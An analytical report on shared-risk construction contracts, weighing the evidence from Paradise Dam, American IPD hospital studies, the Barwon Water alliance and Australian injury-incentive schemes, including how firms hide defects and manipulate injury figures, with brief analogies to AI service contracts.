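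Level 27 Chambers' *Paradise Dam Commission of Inquiry Final Report* (2020) is a summary from a group of barristers, some of whom had represented two of the firms at the inquiry. It reports that the commission found the dam's stability uncertain in floods worse than those of 2011 and 2013. The builders made the dam from layers of roller-compacted concrete, a stiff mix that heavy rollers press into place, and its resistance to sliding depends on the bond between the layers. The designers took their figures for that bond from a specialist adviser, and one of the figures was not conservative. No member of the alliance tested the bond's strength in a laboratory or on site, and nobody properly reviewed the concrete design. The alliance had an index for finding poor joints during construction, but applied it in ways that hid some of the problems.

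The dam safety regulator met the designers of Paradise Dam in February 2004. Notes of the meeting, quoted in the Paradise Dam Commission of Inquiry's discussion paper *Governance*, list procedures for confirming the design values among the regulator's main concerns. *Governance* also asks whether an alliance was the right way to build the dam, but Level 27 Chambers reports no finding that the contract caused the dam's problems.

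The usual alliance formula would have given the members little reason to run the test. In the earlier example, a firm wanted the £1 million inspection because the pool would otherwise have paid for the mistake. At Paradise, the doubts arose about a decade after the alliance designed the dam. A test would have added to the project's cost at once, and a bad result would have added more, while most of the benefit would have gone to whoever owned the dam later.

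Burnett Water, a company the government had set up to develop the dam, commissioned it. SunWater, the state's dam operator, became the owner later, when it took over Burnett Water in October 2005. In *Inquiry finds range of issues with Paradise Dam* (2020), the Queensland Government announced that it had accepted all eight of the commission's recommendations for future projects. They included physical tests of critical design values and compulsory independent reviews. The commission also wanted the organisation that would own or operate a dam to have a say in its design and construction, preferably as a member of the alliance if there was one.

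## American hospitals and laboratories built under integrated project delivery

Eden Medical Center is a 164-bed hospital in Castro Valley, near San Francisco. Its owner, the non-profit group Sutter Health, built it under a single contract with 11 signatories, who shared the risk and reward. A simpler integrated project delivery contract has three signatories: the owner, the architect and the builder. *An Unprecedented 11 Partners Propel Integrated Project Delivery*, a progress report in the trade magazine Engineering News-Record, reports that Sutter's project manager, Digby Christian, wanted to talk directly to the main designers and specialist trades. The partners therefore included the structural and mechanical engineers, the electrical contractor and the fire-sprinkler firm, along with the architect, Devenney Group, and the builder, DPR Construction. Under ordinary contracts, the electrical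 and sprinkler firms would probably have been DPR's subcontractors.

The hospital opened on 1 December 2012. According to ENR's *California Hospital a Success Story for Integrated Project Delivery 'on Steroids'*, DPR reported that the team had finished six weeks early, within the $320 million budget and without any claims. Sutter covered all the partners' costs, and they received 80 per cent of the profit they had expected at the start.

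Unlike the firms in the Australian case studies, Eden's partners lost a substantial part of their expected profit, yet nobody made a claim. They may have been free to make one, if their contract followed Sutter's standard agreement, which its lawyer, Will Lichtig, wrote in 2005. Post reports that Lichtig limited liability instead of including a full no-blame clause, so that the parties could still use their insurance. Under that agreement, they could sue each other for negligence, meaning conduct below the standard of care expected of a competent professional.

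When the hospital was 70 per cent complete, the team had made 333 requests for information, the forms on which builders ask designers to clarify the drawings. DPR put the usual number for such a hospital at 3,000. Sutter had ordered 26 changes; DPR would have expected about 400. Both comparison figures came from DPR, which had an interest in the project's reputation. But Chris Murray, a supervisor at the state agency that reviews hospital construction, also told ENR there had been fewer and smaller changes than usual, and less rework.

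It is hard to say how much of this was due to the contract. Julie Schmidt of the sprinkler firm thought such a partnership depended on good firms and a good leader, and gave Christian much of the credit. James Mobley of Devenney said both the designers and the builders had underestimated the effort.

Sutter kept using the method. Five of Eden's partners were also among the 12 on another Sutter hospital project, so they had more to lose from a quarrel than their share of one project's profit. ENR's *Sutter Health Shares Risks and Rewards* describes a later contract in which 16 firms put all their profit at risk to build a $2 billion hospital campus in San Francisco. Few other owners have gone so far. AIA Contract Documents' *The IPD Incentive* (2022) explains that large teams take a long time to agree on one contract, and that insurance and legal precedent are poorly suited to collective agreements.

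### Thirty-five projects compared

El Asmar, Hanna and Loh (2013), in *Quantifying Performance for the Integrated Project Delivery System*, compared 12 IPD projects with 23 delivered by other methods. They asked companies that had completed IPD projects to identify those projects and similar non-IPD ones. About half of the 35 were healthcare buildings and about a quarter were university research laboratories. Most were in the Midwest or California, and costs ranged from $5 million to about $400 million. The builders supplied the data because they usually hold most of the records.

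The researchers compared the two groups on 31 measures, including several on defects. "Deficiency issues" arise during construction and include failed inspections. Punch-list items are unfinished or unsatisfactory details that remain at handover. Warranty costs are for faults that appear in the first year of use, and latent-defect costs are for those that appear later.

The last column of the table gives the *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two groups really performed alike. Researchers commonly call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

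| Measure | Median, IPD | Median, other projects | Projects with data (IPD / other) | Published *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficiency issues per $1m | 0.2 | 1.4 | 8 / 13 | 0.001 |
| Punch-list items per $1m | 8.98 | 32.39 | 6 / 22 | 0.013 |
| Warranty costs | Up to 0.5% of project cost | Up to 0.5% of project cost | 7 / 18 | 0.040 |
| Latent-defect costs | Up to 0.5% of project cost | Up to 0.5% of project cost | 7 / 17 | 0.442 |
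| Cost growth | 3.0% | 3.1% | 7 / 23 | 0.471 |

At these rates, a $50 million laboratory built under IPD would have 10 deficiency issues during construction and about 450 punch-list items at handover, compared with 70 and about 1,620 under another method. Warranty costs were lower under IPD, although the typical project in both groups fell into the same cost band.

The injury figures are less encouraging. Recordable injuries, which American employers must log, did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.491). IPD projects had fewer lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off the job, per million dollars spent, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.083). Nor was there a significant difference in lost-time injuries per hour worked, a more common measure of risk that was available for fewer projects. Nobody died on any of the 35 projects.

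### How many results survive

Fourteen of the 31 measures showed a significant advantage for IPD. That number depends on some generous choices.

In *Modeling and Benchmarking Performance for the Integrated Project Delivery (IPD) System*, a doctoral dissertation on the same data, El Asmar (2012) explains that some of the 12 IPD projects used IPD's working practices but had no multiparty contract. El Asmar called these projects "IPD-ish" and left them out of the tests, so no test included more than eight IPD projects.

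The tests were also one-sided, meaning that they checked for a difference in one direction only, which halves the *p*-value if the difference lies that way. El Asmar and colleagues justified this by citing earlier research in which more collaborative methods had usually done better. But they did not always test in the direction they had predicted. The dissertation's printouts show that the *p*-value for rework, 0.173, comes from a test of whether IPD projects had more rework than the others. On average they had slightly more, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The published *p*-values for latent defects and cost per square foot also come from tests of whether IPD did worse.

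Two-sided tests, which allow for a difference in either direction, are fairer here. Their *p*-values are double the one-sided ones, according to the 2013 article.

Even if IPD made no difference to anything, 31 tests at the 0.05 level would be expected to produce one or two significant results. The Bonferroni correction addresses this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/31, or about 0.0016. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and is designed to keep false positives to about 5 per cent of the results that pass.

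| Test | Number that pass | Measures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided, as published | 14 | All those El Asmar and colleagues reported as significant |
| Two-sided | 8 | Time to process changes, requests for information, deficiency issues, number of punch-list items, cost of punch-list items, resubmitted documents, construction waste, overhead and profit |
| Two-sided with Benjamini–Hochberg | 4 | Time to process changes, requests for information, deficiency issues, cost of punch-list items |
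| Two-sided with Bonferroni | 2 | Time to process changes, requests for information |

Rounding affects some of these counts. The article gives *p* = 0.001 for both deficiency issues and requests for information. Doubled, that could be anything from 0.001 to 0.003, on either side of the Bonferroni threshold. The dissertation gives four decimal places. When doubled, its value for deficiency issues (0.0013) fails and its value for requests for information (0.0006) passes. The published value for the time taken to answer requests is 0.025, which would double to exactly 0.05, but the fuller figure of 0.0253 narrowly fails the two-sided test.

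Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the faster paperwork, and probably for the lower count of deficiencies too. The warranty result is much weaker, with a two-sided *p*-value of 0.08. The result for construction waste depends on the choice of test. El Asmar ran two kinds of test on every measure and reported the one that seemed to suit the data better. For waste, the other test gave a one-sided *p*-value of 0.077, which is not significant even before doubling it to get the two-sided value.

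The small sample also makes it risky to treat "no significant difference" as "no difference". El Asmar and colleagues concluded that IPD delivers better buildings faster "at no significant cost premium", but the median IPD building cost $372 per square foot, against $306 for the others, after adjustment for location and date. With only seven IPD projects in that comparison, the difference could be real or due to chance.

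### What the builders counted

Statistical corrections can't remove bias from the data. The researchers tried to include every IPD project they could find, which limited the companies' ability to leave out bad ones. The companies had more freedom to choose the comparison projects, and one enthusiastic about IPD might have picked ordinary projects that went badly, perhaps unintentionally. DPR, the builder of Eden, was among the companies that supplied data.

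The builders also supplied the defect counts, and a low count may partly reflect low reporting. Some deficiency issues are hard to hide because an outside inspector may find them. Requests for information are easier to avoid because designers and builders who share an office can settle a question without a form. El Asmar and colleagues checked whether IPD teams were replacing the forms with phone calls and emails, and found no significant difference. To measure overall quality, the builders rated each building's systems from "economy" to "premium". These ratings may partly reflect what the owner ordered, since a well-built economy roof could still get a low score.

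The latent-defect result is very weak evidence either way. Latent-defect costs start only after the one-year warranty ends, and El Asmar's 2012 dissertation included projects finished as late as that year, so some of the buildings had hardly had time to develop such faults. At Paradise Dam, doubts about the concrete took about a decade to emerge.

None of the 12 IPD projects had legal claims, while three of the 23 comparison projects did. Supporters of shared-risk contracts would expect this, but the numbers are very small. If three of the 35 projects had been chosen at random, all three would have been comparison projects about 27 per cent of the time.

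The study has another limitation as evidence about pooled liability. El Asmar and colleagues defined IPD by its multiparty contract and the early involvement of the main firms. They did not require the firms to share gains and losses, and only about two-thirds of the IPD projects had incentive clauses. The builders were also chosen differently. On all but one of the IPD projects, the owner negotiated with a builder instead of taking competitive bids, so some of the advantage may come from hiring better builders.

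### Contract or team

An earlier survey, *Last Planner and Integrated Project Delivery* (Cho and Ballard, 2011), covered 49 projects that used Last Planner, a system for keeping work flowing steadily from one task to the next. Projects with IPD did not save significantly more time or money than those without it, but projects that used Last Planner more fully tended to perform better.

El Asmar and colleagues objected that time and cost are too narrow a test, because an owner may spend any savings on a better building. That is possible, and their own data showed no cost advantage either. But every team in Cho and Ballard's sample already used some of the same planning methods, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the contract's effect, and the contract made no visible difference. Cho and Ballard caution that their sample size and data quality limit how far anyone can generalise from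 it.

A larger study, funded mainly by the Charles Pankow Foundation, covered 204 buildings. Its principal investigator, Keith Molenaar, told ENR he was most surprised that the delivery method did not significantly predict success. "Team integration and group cohesion are better indicators," he said. The Construction Industry Institute's *Maximizing Success in Integrated Projects* defines integration as the degree to which the main designers and builders come together for a common purpose. A cohesive team has compatible personalities, is committed to the project's goals and communicates efficiently.

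The contract may matter even though this finding seems to show that it doesn't. *Impact of Team Integration and Group Cohesion on Project Delivery Performance*, the study's peer-reviewed article, reports that the delivery method had a significant effect on how integrated the team was, and that integration in turn affected the schedule. Suppose a contract brings an electrician into the early design meetings, and the electrician spots a clash between the cables and the ventilation ducts. If researchers then compare projects whose teams are equally integrated, the contract will appear to have no effect, even though it was the reason the electrician was there.

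The article also reports that teams were more integrated when the builder and specialist trades joined before the early design stage. Teams were more cohesive when the contract required firms to open their books and the owner chose the builder for its qualifications, and cohesive teams had lower cost growth. An owner can arrange these conditions without asking anyone to share losses. Robert Leicht, the lead author of a guide based on the study, said in ENR's *Pankow Foundation Releases Free Owner's Guide for Maximizing Integrated Building Teams* that even owners bound by procurement rules have opportunities to integrate their teams. The deployer of an AI agent could similarly test a model and a connector together before launch without a shared-risk pool.

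The evidence on teams also has a weakness, because people who have just finished a successful project are likely to remember their colleagues fondly. Good teamwork may improve results, but good results may also lead people to rate the teamwork highly.

### Newer comparisons

*Comparative Analysis of Project Performance Between Different Project Delivery Systems* (Ibrahim and Hanna, 2019) covers 109 projects, about 18 of which used IPD. The others used one of three methods. In design-bid-build, the owner has the design finished before hiring a builder. In design-build, one company or team is responsible for both design and construction. In construction management at risk, the builder usually advises on the design and then builds for a guaranteed maximum price.

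IPD did significantly better than design-bid-build on all eight measures, including cost growth, delays and punch-list items. It did significantly better than construction management at risk only on the number of requests for information and the time taken to process changes. It did significantly better than design-build only on the time taken to process changes and the rated quality of the building's systems.

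This pattern suggests that much of IPD's advantage comes from involving the builder early, which the other two methods also do to some extent. A multiparty contract may add more, but about 18 projects are too few to establish or rule out a moderate effect. Ibrahim and Hanna also drew on the 2013 survey, so some projects may appear in both studies.

Hanna, Zhu and Morrison (2023), in *Integrated Project Delivery (IPD) for Healthcare Projects*, studied 31 healthcare projects, nine of them IPD. They worked with a large contractor that had tried IPD on two projects, and the method's supporters there wanted figures to persuade their colleagues. Costs grew less on the IPD projects than on those with construction management at risk, but construction was slightly slower. The researchers collected injury figures but did not report them, citing earlier research that found safety depended on a company's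 culture and not on the delivery method. Ibrahim and Hanna's eight measures did not include injuries or latent defects either, so the newer comparisons add nothing to the 2013 findings on both.

The dissertation behind the 2013 article comes closest to comparing contract and team directly. El Asmar combined the measures into one score for each of the 35 projects and looked for features associated with high scores. A group of contract terms typical of IPD accounted for 32 per cent of the variation in scores. Two groups of social features, including open accounts, a joint leadership team and how well the builder got on with the other firms, accounted for 51 per cent. These categories overlap, because a contract can require open accounts and a leadership team. Hanna and colleagues also point out that the score relied partly on subjective weights.

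El Asmar also separately tested liability waivers, the nearest American equivalent of a no-blame clause. Projects with waivers tended to score better, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.077). Waivers also tended to appear alongside multiparty contracts and early involvement, so even a significant result could not have shown that giving up the right to sue improved the scores.

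## The Barwon Water Alliance and its missing defect reports

The builders in the American studies supplied their own defect counts, so a low count could have meant either careful work or patchy reporting. On a large water programme in Victoria, Australia, the managers knew that a low count came from patchy reporting. Barwon Water, which supplies the Geelong region, formed an alliance in 2009 to build 129 pipelines, treatment plants, pump stations and other works over five years for A$375 million. By 2011, rework was delaying the alliance's projects by an average of about three weeks, yet its contractors had filed no non-conformance reports, which formally record work that fails its specification.

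The fullest account is *Praxis of Rework Mitigation in Construction* (Love, Ackermann and colleagues, 2016), which draws on 26 interviews, site visits and the alliance's own documents. Two of its six authors were managers at the alliance. Two more, Peter Love of Curtin University and John Morrison, who runs a coaching firm, had helped the alliance introduce the programme that the paper assesses.

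### Who had signed

The alliance had three members: Barwon Water, an engineering consultancy that did the design, and a large construction company. The construction company managed the projects but left most of the building to smaller contractors, which bid for each job. The Australian Water Association's undated trade article *How much is rework costing your water business* puts the smaller contractors' share of the work at about 90 per cent.

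These contractors had won their work by ordinary tender and had not signed the shared-risk contract, so its no-blame clause did not protect them. Barwon is therefore mainly evidence about what happens between the firms that sign such a contract and the firms outside it. A shared-risk contract for an AI service would also leave some firms outside, since each signatory would have its own suppliers.

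By 2011 the delays had cost the alliance more than A$1 million in management, supervision and similar expenses. It expected the total to pass A$3 million over the five years if nothing changed, and estimated that the contractors would lose at least five times as much. On those figures, at least five-sixths of the cost fell on firms outside the pool. The contractors already had good reason to do the work properly but little reason to report defects in it.

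### Why nobody reported a fault

Suppose a contractor finds that its crew has laid a pipe on a badly prepared bed. It can file a report, or dig up the pipe and lay it again before anyone notices. The repair costs about the same either way, but the report leaves a record of the mistake with the company that will award the next job.

Love and colleagues attributed the missing reports largely to fear of blame and of damage to the firms' reputations. People also regarded rework as a normal part of the job. Morrison told the Australian Water Association that contractors were uncomfortable reporting mistakes in an industry where "program and budget are kings", and that they were tempted to hide them or fix them on the fly.

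The alliance's managers knew from their own inspections that the work had faults, but they felt they lacked the systems, contractual power and relationships to get contractors to identify them. A concerted effort had improved the reporting of safety and environmental incidents, but nobody had done the same for quality. Nobody had tried to add up the cost of rework either, because people saw rework as proof of failure.

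The construction company inside the alliance had a similar problem. Its parent organisation saw non-conformance reports as a sign of bad programme management, so staff tended to avoid filing them. The company had agreed to share losses with its partners, but this did not change how it judged its own staff. Adding the contractors to the pool might not, on its own, have produced many more reports.

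This was not unique to Barwon. *Making sense of rework and its unintended consequence in projects* (Love, Smith and colleagues, 2019) found that project managers ignored company-wide procedures or changed them to suit their own goals, and dismissed recording non-conformances as unimportant.

### The rework prevention programme

The alliance began by asking its contractors where things were going wrong. They named pipe bedding, joints and fittings, surveying, and concrete. In its own workshops, the alliance attributed the problems to poor knowledge of quality requirements and construction methods, and to weak supervision on site. An independent facilitator ran forums where contractors could discuss their mistakes.

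The alliance had been choosing contractors mainly on price, but now gave more weight to their ability. It assigned a full-time supervisor to any contractor it considered risky. Some of its designs had been hard for the construction team to build or understand, so designers now had to visit the site when the detailed design was 30 per cent complete, and again once construction began. Before each task, crews filled in a "start card" that listed the hazards and the precautions they had taken.

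Managers also cut their 21 performance measures to eight and introduced flow charts to replace manuals that people had been ignoring. One of the eight measures was subcontractor performance, which made up half of a category worth 15 per cent of the alliance's score. Staff recorded 1,060 lessons from finished and current projects, and after each project everyone in the alliance received an email with the three most important lessons.

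Contractors had to sign a code of conduct card listing behaviour that the alliance would not tolerate, including falsely signing quality documents and failing to report a non-conformance immediately. The programme therefore made it safer to admit a mistake and riskier to hide one, whereas a no-blame clause by itself only makes it safer to admit one. Nothing in Love and colleagues' account suggests that the contractors ever joined the shared-risk contract.

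### What followed

The two accounts agree that things improved, but their figures differ.

| | Love and colleagues | Australian Water Association |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents and near misses | From 10 a month to fewer than three | From eight a month to five |
| Delivery | From three weeks late on average to all on time | On-time delivery improved by 45% |
| Cost | Contractors' requests for contract variations halved | Cost under-runs improved by 50% |
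| Staff satisfaction | | Up 20% |

Incidents fell by more than 70 per cent in Love and colleagues' account and by about 38 per cent in the trade article. Love and colleagues took their later figures from a workshop held several months after the launch, when enthusiasm was probably high. The trade article may average over a longer period, so its smaller improvement is safer to rely on.

Even that improvement is hard to credit to the programme. There was no control group of similar projects. The alliance started a separate safety programme at about the same time, and its crews were gaining experience anyway. Neither account adjusts the monthly totals for hours worked, so they could fall just because crews worked less. Incidents had also peaked in November and December, partly because of fatigue and stress, so the comparison depends on which months it covers.

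Changes in reporting also make the figures harder to interpret. If people became more willing to report near misses, the recorded total would rise even on a safer site, and the true improvement would be larger than it looks. But a crew that has just signed a card promising "no harm" might keep a near miss to itself, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

The evidence on defects themselves is the weakest. Contractors started to file non-conformance reports, which is probably the programme's clearest success, but Love and colleagues don't say how many, and the earlier count of zero would have been useless as a baseline. They measured rework by counting change orders, which fell by more than half. A change order can result from a mistake, an unclear drawing or a client's new idea. Sending designers to the site could have reduced all three kinds without making anyone lay pipes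 better.

### Coaching without an alliance

Barwon Water took over the programme in 2014, as planned. According to GIRI's *Developing collaborative and less adversarial project teams through coaching*, it has since awarded its projects by open tender. (GIRI, the Get It Right Initiative, is a British non-profit organisation that campaigns against construction errors.)

Barwon Water kept ordinary fixed-price contracts for an urgent pipeline and reservoir near the town of Colac, but hired Morrison's firm to coach the teams. Four sets of works had to go ahead at the same time in a confined area. *Developing Collaborative and Less Adversarial Project Teams Through Coaching* (Ahiaga-Dagbui and Juffermans, 2019) describes ground rules agreed before work began and monthly workshops at which people rated their own and each other's behaviour. Bidders had to commit to taking part, and Barwon Water paid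 for their time.

Ahiaga-Dagbui and Juffermans report good results, and Barwon Water extended the coaching to three more major projects. But they give no defect counts, and Juffermans worked for Barwon Water while Ahiaga-Dagbui had helped to develop the programme. Still, after five years in an alliance, Barwon Water thought it could keep some of the benefits without sharing losses.

### Few faults or few reports

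The number of recorded faults depends on how many faults there are and how many of them people report. The invented sites below have the same amount of work.

| Site | Actual faults | Share reported | Recorded faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| B | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| C | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| D | 100 | 60% | 60 |

A manager who saw only the last column would reward site A and inspect site D. Sites B and C would look identical, though B has ten times as many faults. Love and Matthews observe in *There is Strength in Numbers* that construction companies often treat projects with few non-conformance reports as models of quality. They add that firms commonly disguise rework as a design change, charge it back to a subcontractor or leave it out of the records.

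An independent inspection can help estimate the share of faults that crews report. If an inspector finds 40 faults in a sample of the work and the crews had already reported ten of them, the reporting rate is probably about a quarter. This method tends to overestimate the rate, because obvious faults are more likely to be both reported and found by the inspector. At Barwon, the contractors had reported no faults but the inspections found some, so the managers knew that the zero was false. For comparison, *Unearthing the nature and interplay of quality and safety in construction projects* (Love, Teo and Morrison, 2018) analysed 19,314 non-conformances from 569 projects, an average of about 34 per project.

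Managers can also hide a fault that somebody has reported. *Moving Beyond a Zero Tolerance Mindset* (Love, Matthews and Fang, 2025) describes a project on which a subcontractor's mistake led to a non-conformance costing more than A$100,000. The project manager told the contract administrator to split the cost into smaller amounts, for example under A$10,000, so that senior managers would not notice. Admitting to the full cost could have led to disciplinary action.

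Keeping each entry under A$10,000 would have required at least 11 entries. A count of the reports would then have overstated the number of faults, while a search for expensive faults would have found none. Dividing reports in this way makes it easy to satisfy a contract that judges quality by the number of reports or examines only those above a certain value.

Love and Matthews note that under-reporting is common when firms pay bonuses for good results and punish bad ones. An alliance that ties gainshare to a low defect count could therefore weaken the openness its no-blame clause is meant to encourage, and injury targets carry a similar risk.

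### Melbourne's level crossings

The state of Victoria has a much larger alliance programme in Melbourne, the Level Crossing Removal Project, which is due to remove 110 level crossings between 2015 and 2030. Barwon's managers had to change their approach halfway through, but Love, Matthews and Fang report that this project set out from the start to discuss errors and learn from them.

Its alliance agreement committed the participants to a no-blame culture and joint responsibility for defects, errors and disputes. The project also adopted software that connected the records of all its alliances, so people could share information about errors, non-conformances, rework and safety incidents as they happened. A team working on one crossing could then learn of a mistake at another before repeating it.

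Love and Matthews describe similar habits in an alliance they studied. Supervisors met before work each day, and again at two in the afternoon, to discuss where rework was likely. Love and Matthews believe that a no-blame agreement leads people to talk about errors more or less naturally, but that finding errors quickly and analysing them takes deliberate effort. They also found that the older attitude that every error is preventable and somebody's fault survived to some extent even in alliances.

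A friendly atmosphere can't replace formal checks. In an example from Love, Matthews and Fang, a draftsperson working on a rail viaduct left reinforcement details out of a revised set of drawings. The design team missed the omission because it relied on informal conversations, and the project engineers assumed that someone had checked the drawings. Several large concrete beams had to be demolished and remade, which cost more than A$5 million and caused a six-week delay.

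### The 2022 surveys

Researchers surveyed an alliance on an Australian transport mega-project (the level crossing project, according to Love, Matthews and Fang) to see whether some attitudes to error were associated with less rework. They distinguished an error management culture, in which people expect mistakes and try to find and fix them quickly, from an error aversion culture, in which people fear mistakes and tend to cover them up.

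*Error culture and its impact on rework* (2022) covered the builder, two engineering firms and owner that made up the alliance. A stronger error management culture was associated with a greater ability to reduce rework, and a stronger error aversion culture with a lower one. Matthews, Love and colleagues (2022), in *Error aversion or management*, found the same pattern among subcontractors' workers on four of the alliance's projects. After Barwon, the second result is more interesting because it suggests that attitudes to error also matter among people whose employers are outside the alliance.

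Both surveys measured opinions. Someone who likes a workplace may say it handles mistakes well and also that it has little rework, even if neither is true. Participants in both surveys thought their alliance had less rework than traditionally run projects, but Love, Matthews and Fang acknowledge that "no empirical evidence currently confirms this". An earlier study by Love and others found no significant difference in the cost of rework between traditional and other contracts, though it included no alliances.

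Better records could at first make it harder to compare alliances with traditional projects. An alliance that logs every error will seem to have more rework than a traditional project whose contractors hide theirs. A fair test would need inspectors to look for faults in the same way under both kinds of contract.

Love and Matthews recommend balancing error prevention with error management, but Matthews and colleagues question the usual advice to combine the two, because the cultures pulled in opposite directions in their survey. The viaduct is an argument for keeping at least the ordinary checks, which don't depend on people being afraid to admit mistakes.

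### Injuries during rework

Hidden rework can be dangerous as well as expensive. A crew that quietly repairs a mistake has no plan for the repair, and often too little time and equipment. Love, Matthews and Fang give the example of a subcontractor that misreads a drawing and puts steel reinforcement in the wrong place. Nobody reports the mistake because they fear blame, and a worker later gets hurt while cutting and moving the steel in a confined space under time pressure.

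The size of the danger is uncertain. A figure that circulated at Barwon put injury at nine times as likely during rework as during normal work. The Australian Water Association's figure, from a paper that Morrison co-wrote, is much lower, with injury 64 per cent more likely during rework.

To calculate how dangerous rework is, researchers need to know how many hours people spend on it, which is hard to find out when crews hide it. The alliance estimated that rework took up half a day a week, or a tenth of a five-day week. Morrison guessed that 20 to 30 per cent of water authorities' incidents could happen during rework. Together, those figures would make an hour of rework about two to four times as dangerous as an hour of other work. If crews spent twice as long on rework as they admitted, Morrison's lower figure of 20 per cent would imply no extra danger.

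Across 569 projects, non-conformances were positively associated with injuries (*p* < 0.01). This does not prove that rework caused the injuries, because large projects tend to have more of both than small ones, and badly run projects probably do too. Love, Teo and colleagues (2018), in *Reduce rework, improve safety*, interviewed employees of an Australian construction company and found that similar conditions came before rework and before safety incidents. Better planning might therefore prevent some injuries even on jobs with no rework.

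### What rework costs

Estimates of the cost of rework vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Some combine quality problems with change orders and reach 12.4 per cent of contract value. The American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) summarises figures that Love published in 2026, based on one contractor's actual costs. Rework before completion averaged 0.38 per cent of contract value, ranging from 0.01 to 3.67 per cent between projects. The contractor had under-reported these costs by 300 per cent, which presumably means that the true cost was about four times the recorded cost.

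There were no data on repairs after completion. The contractor's quality managers guessed that these cost about as much again, which would bring the average to 0.76 per cent, but evidence is scarcest for late defects of this kind.

Barwon's forecast was much higher. The alliance's A$3 million and the contractors' A$15 million together would have been nearly 5 per cent of the programme's value. But the forecast included the cost of delays and was for what would happen if nobody acted.

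At Love's average, a A$100 million project would have A$760,000 of rework. A builder with a 3 per cent profit margin would notice that, since it is about a quarter of the profit. In an alliance where the firms bear half of any overrun, they would together lose A$380,000, less whatever the target cost already allowed for rework. Avoiding a share of that loss gives each firm only a modest incentive to report a fault that might embarrass one of them in front of its next client.

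## Injury targets and shared rewards on large infrastructure projects

Barwon's contractors kept quiet about faulty work partly because they might lose the next job if they reported it. Firms have similar reasons to keep quiet about injuries, and some Australian alliances gave them another reason by tying gainshare to the injury figures. *The Use of Commercial Frameworks to Drive Exceptional Health & Safety Performance* (2016), from the RMIT Centre for Construction Work Health and Safety Research in Melbourne, describes how this worked. The researchers interviewed 32 people who had worked on large projects: 24 in Australia, seven in Britain and one in the United States. Thirteen worked for clients and 19 for contractors.

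The Victorian government's transport-building programme, a large client, paid for the research. The researchers promised anonymity, which probably made interviewees more open about doctored figures. But the interviews mostly record opinions, and the study does not compare injury rates under different kinds of contract.

### From a bonus to a penalty

Some earlier alliances paid firms extra gainshare for beating an agreed minimum safety score. The score was based mainly on "leading indicators", which measure work meant to prevent accidents, such as inspections and training. Poor results on "lagging indicators", which measure harm that has already happened, could cancel the bonus. The usual lagging indicator was the number of lost-time injuries per million hours worked.

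Later contracts dropped the bonus because owners had come to see safety as a basic part of the job. The law in Victoria also requires employers to remove or reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, so a bonus could mean paying firms to obey the law. Firms could still earn gainshare in other ways, but they lost some of it if their safety figures fell below an agreed level or somebody was seriously hurt.

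One client's safety director described a sliding scale of penalties for injuries. An injury that kept someone off work for up to ten days cost the firms nothing. After that, the penalty rose by A$20,000 a day, reaching A$1 million at 60 days. On another project, a death or permanent disability would have cost the firms half their fee, which was tens of millions of dollars. A second would have cost them nearly all the rest.

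A large penalty early in a project can leave firms with little more to lose, as can an overrun that uses up their at-risk fee. Some owners therefore let firms earn money back through good scores on preventive work. One client's safety manager said firms could recover up to half of what they had lost.

### The third injury

Suppose three firms in an alliance will share a bonus of A$600,000 equally if they have no more than two lost-time injuries in a year. They have already had two when a labourer hurts his back and needs a week's rest. If he stays at home, the alliance records a third injury and loses the bonus. If his manager persuades him to come in and answer the phone, the alliance records no lost time and keeps it. The owner reimburses his wages, which are the same either way.

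Each firm gains A$200,000 if he stays silent. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner finds out, takes back the bonus and fines each firm. The fine would have to exceed A$1.8 million per firm to make honesty the cheaper choice. In general, if a firm's share of the bonus is *B* and the chance of discovery is *q*, the fine has to exceed *B*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

Sharing the bonus also discourages firms from checking each other's injury reports. Firms in an alliance have a reason to look for each other's bad welds because they share the cost of repairs. But the bonus depends only on recorded injuries, so if one firm hides an injury, its partners gain too. A pool of AI companies that paid its members for every month without a reported incident would give them the same reason to ignore incidents that other members hid.

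Replacing the bonus with a penalty does not solve this, because the firms still save money when an injured worker returns early. On the sliding scale, an injured labourer costs the firms A$600,000 if he stays at home for 40 days and A$100,000 if he returns to desk work after 15. The number of days lost is the same whether the early return to lighter work was good for him or his employer pushed him into it.

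### How firms managed the numbers

A client's safety manager said that when a worker got hurt, someone from the project would go along to the doctor, promise to find the worker suitable duties, and ask for a certificate that did not declare the worker unfit for work. A contractor's safety manager had come under "extreme pressure" to manipulate injury figures because bonuses depended on them. On one project, the client had agreed to pay a safety incentive before somebody noticed that an injury recorded as needing only medical treatment should have counted as a lost-time injury.

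An alliance manager admitted that firms moved injured people to office work to avoid recording lost time. He called it "a bit of nonsense", because hiding the statistic could also hide a problem that needed fixing.

Better injury figures are weak evidence that an incentive works. The RMIT researchers cite an American comparison by the Construction Industry Institute, in which fast-track projects had better safety records than slower ones, even though time pressure tends to make sites more dangerous. The fast-track projects had used safety incentives three times as often. The institute acknowledged that the incentives might have made the work safer or might only have changed what people reported.

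Counting preventive work instead of injuries caused other problems. One contractor's safety manager pointed out that a firm holding 50 useless safety talks would look better than one holding ten good ones. Another alliance had a target for monthly site inspections by its leaders, some of whom were accountants. They wandered into areas closed off for machinery, and the alliance had to move some of them for their own safety. Another manager, asked to choose targets for his project, picked something he already planned to do.

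An analysis of the Regional Rail Link, a large railway programme in Victoria, Australia, found that some preventive activities increased after injuries had risen. A high score for preventive activity could therefore mean that managers were reacting to a bad month. One alliance improved its measure by tracking the proportion of problems found on safety walks that staff had fixed, instead of the number of walks. Managers could still record only the easy problems, but staff had to fix those problems to raise the score.

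### Whether the contract made a difference

Clients disagreed about whether alliances were safer. One safety director said alliances had performed more than 100 per cent better on safety than projects with ordinary design-and-construct contracts. A contract manager for another client did not think anyone could draw that conclusion. Most contractors said they managed safety the same way whatever the contract. One project manager estimated that 95 to 98 per cent of people on a project did their daily work no differently in an alliance.

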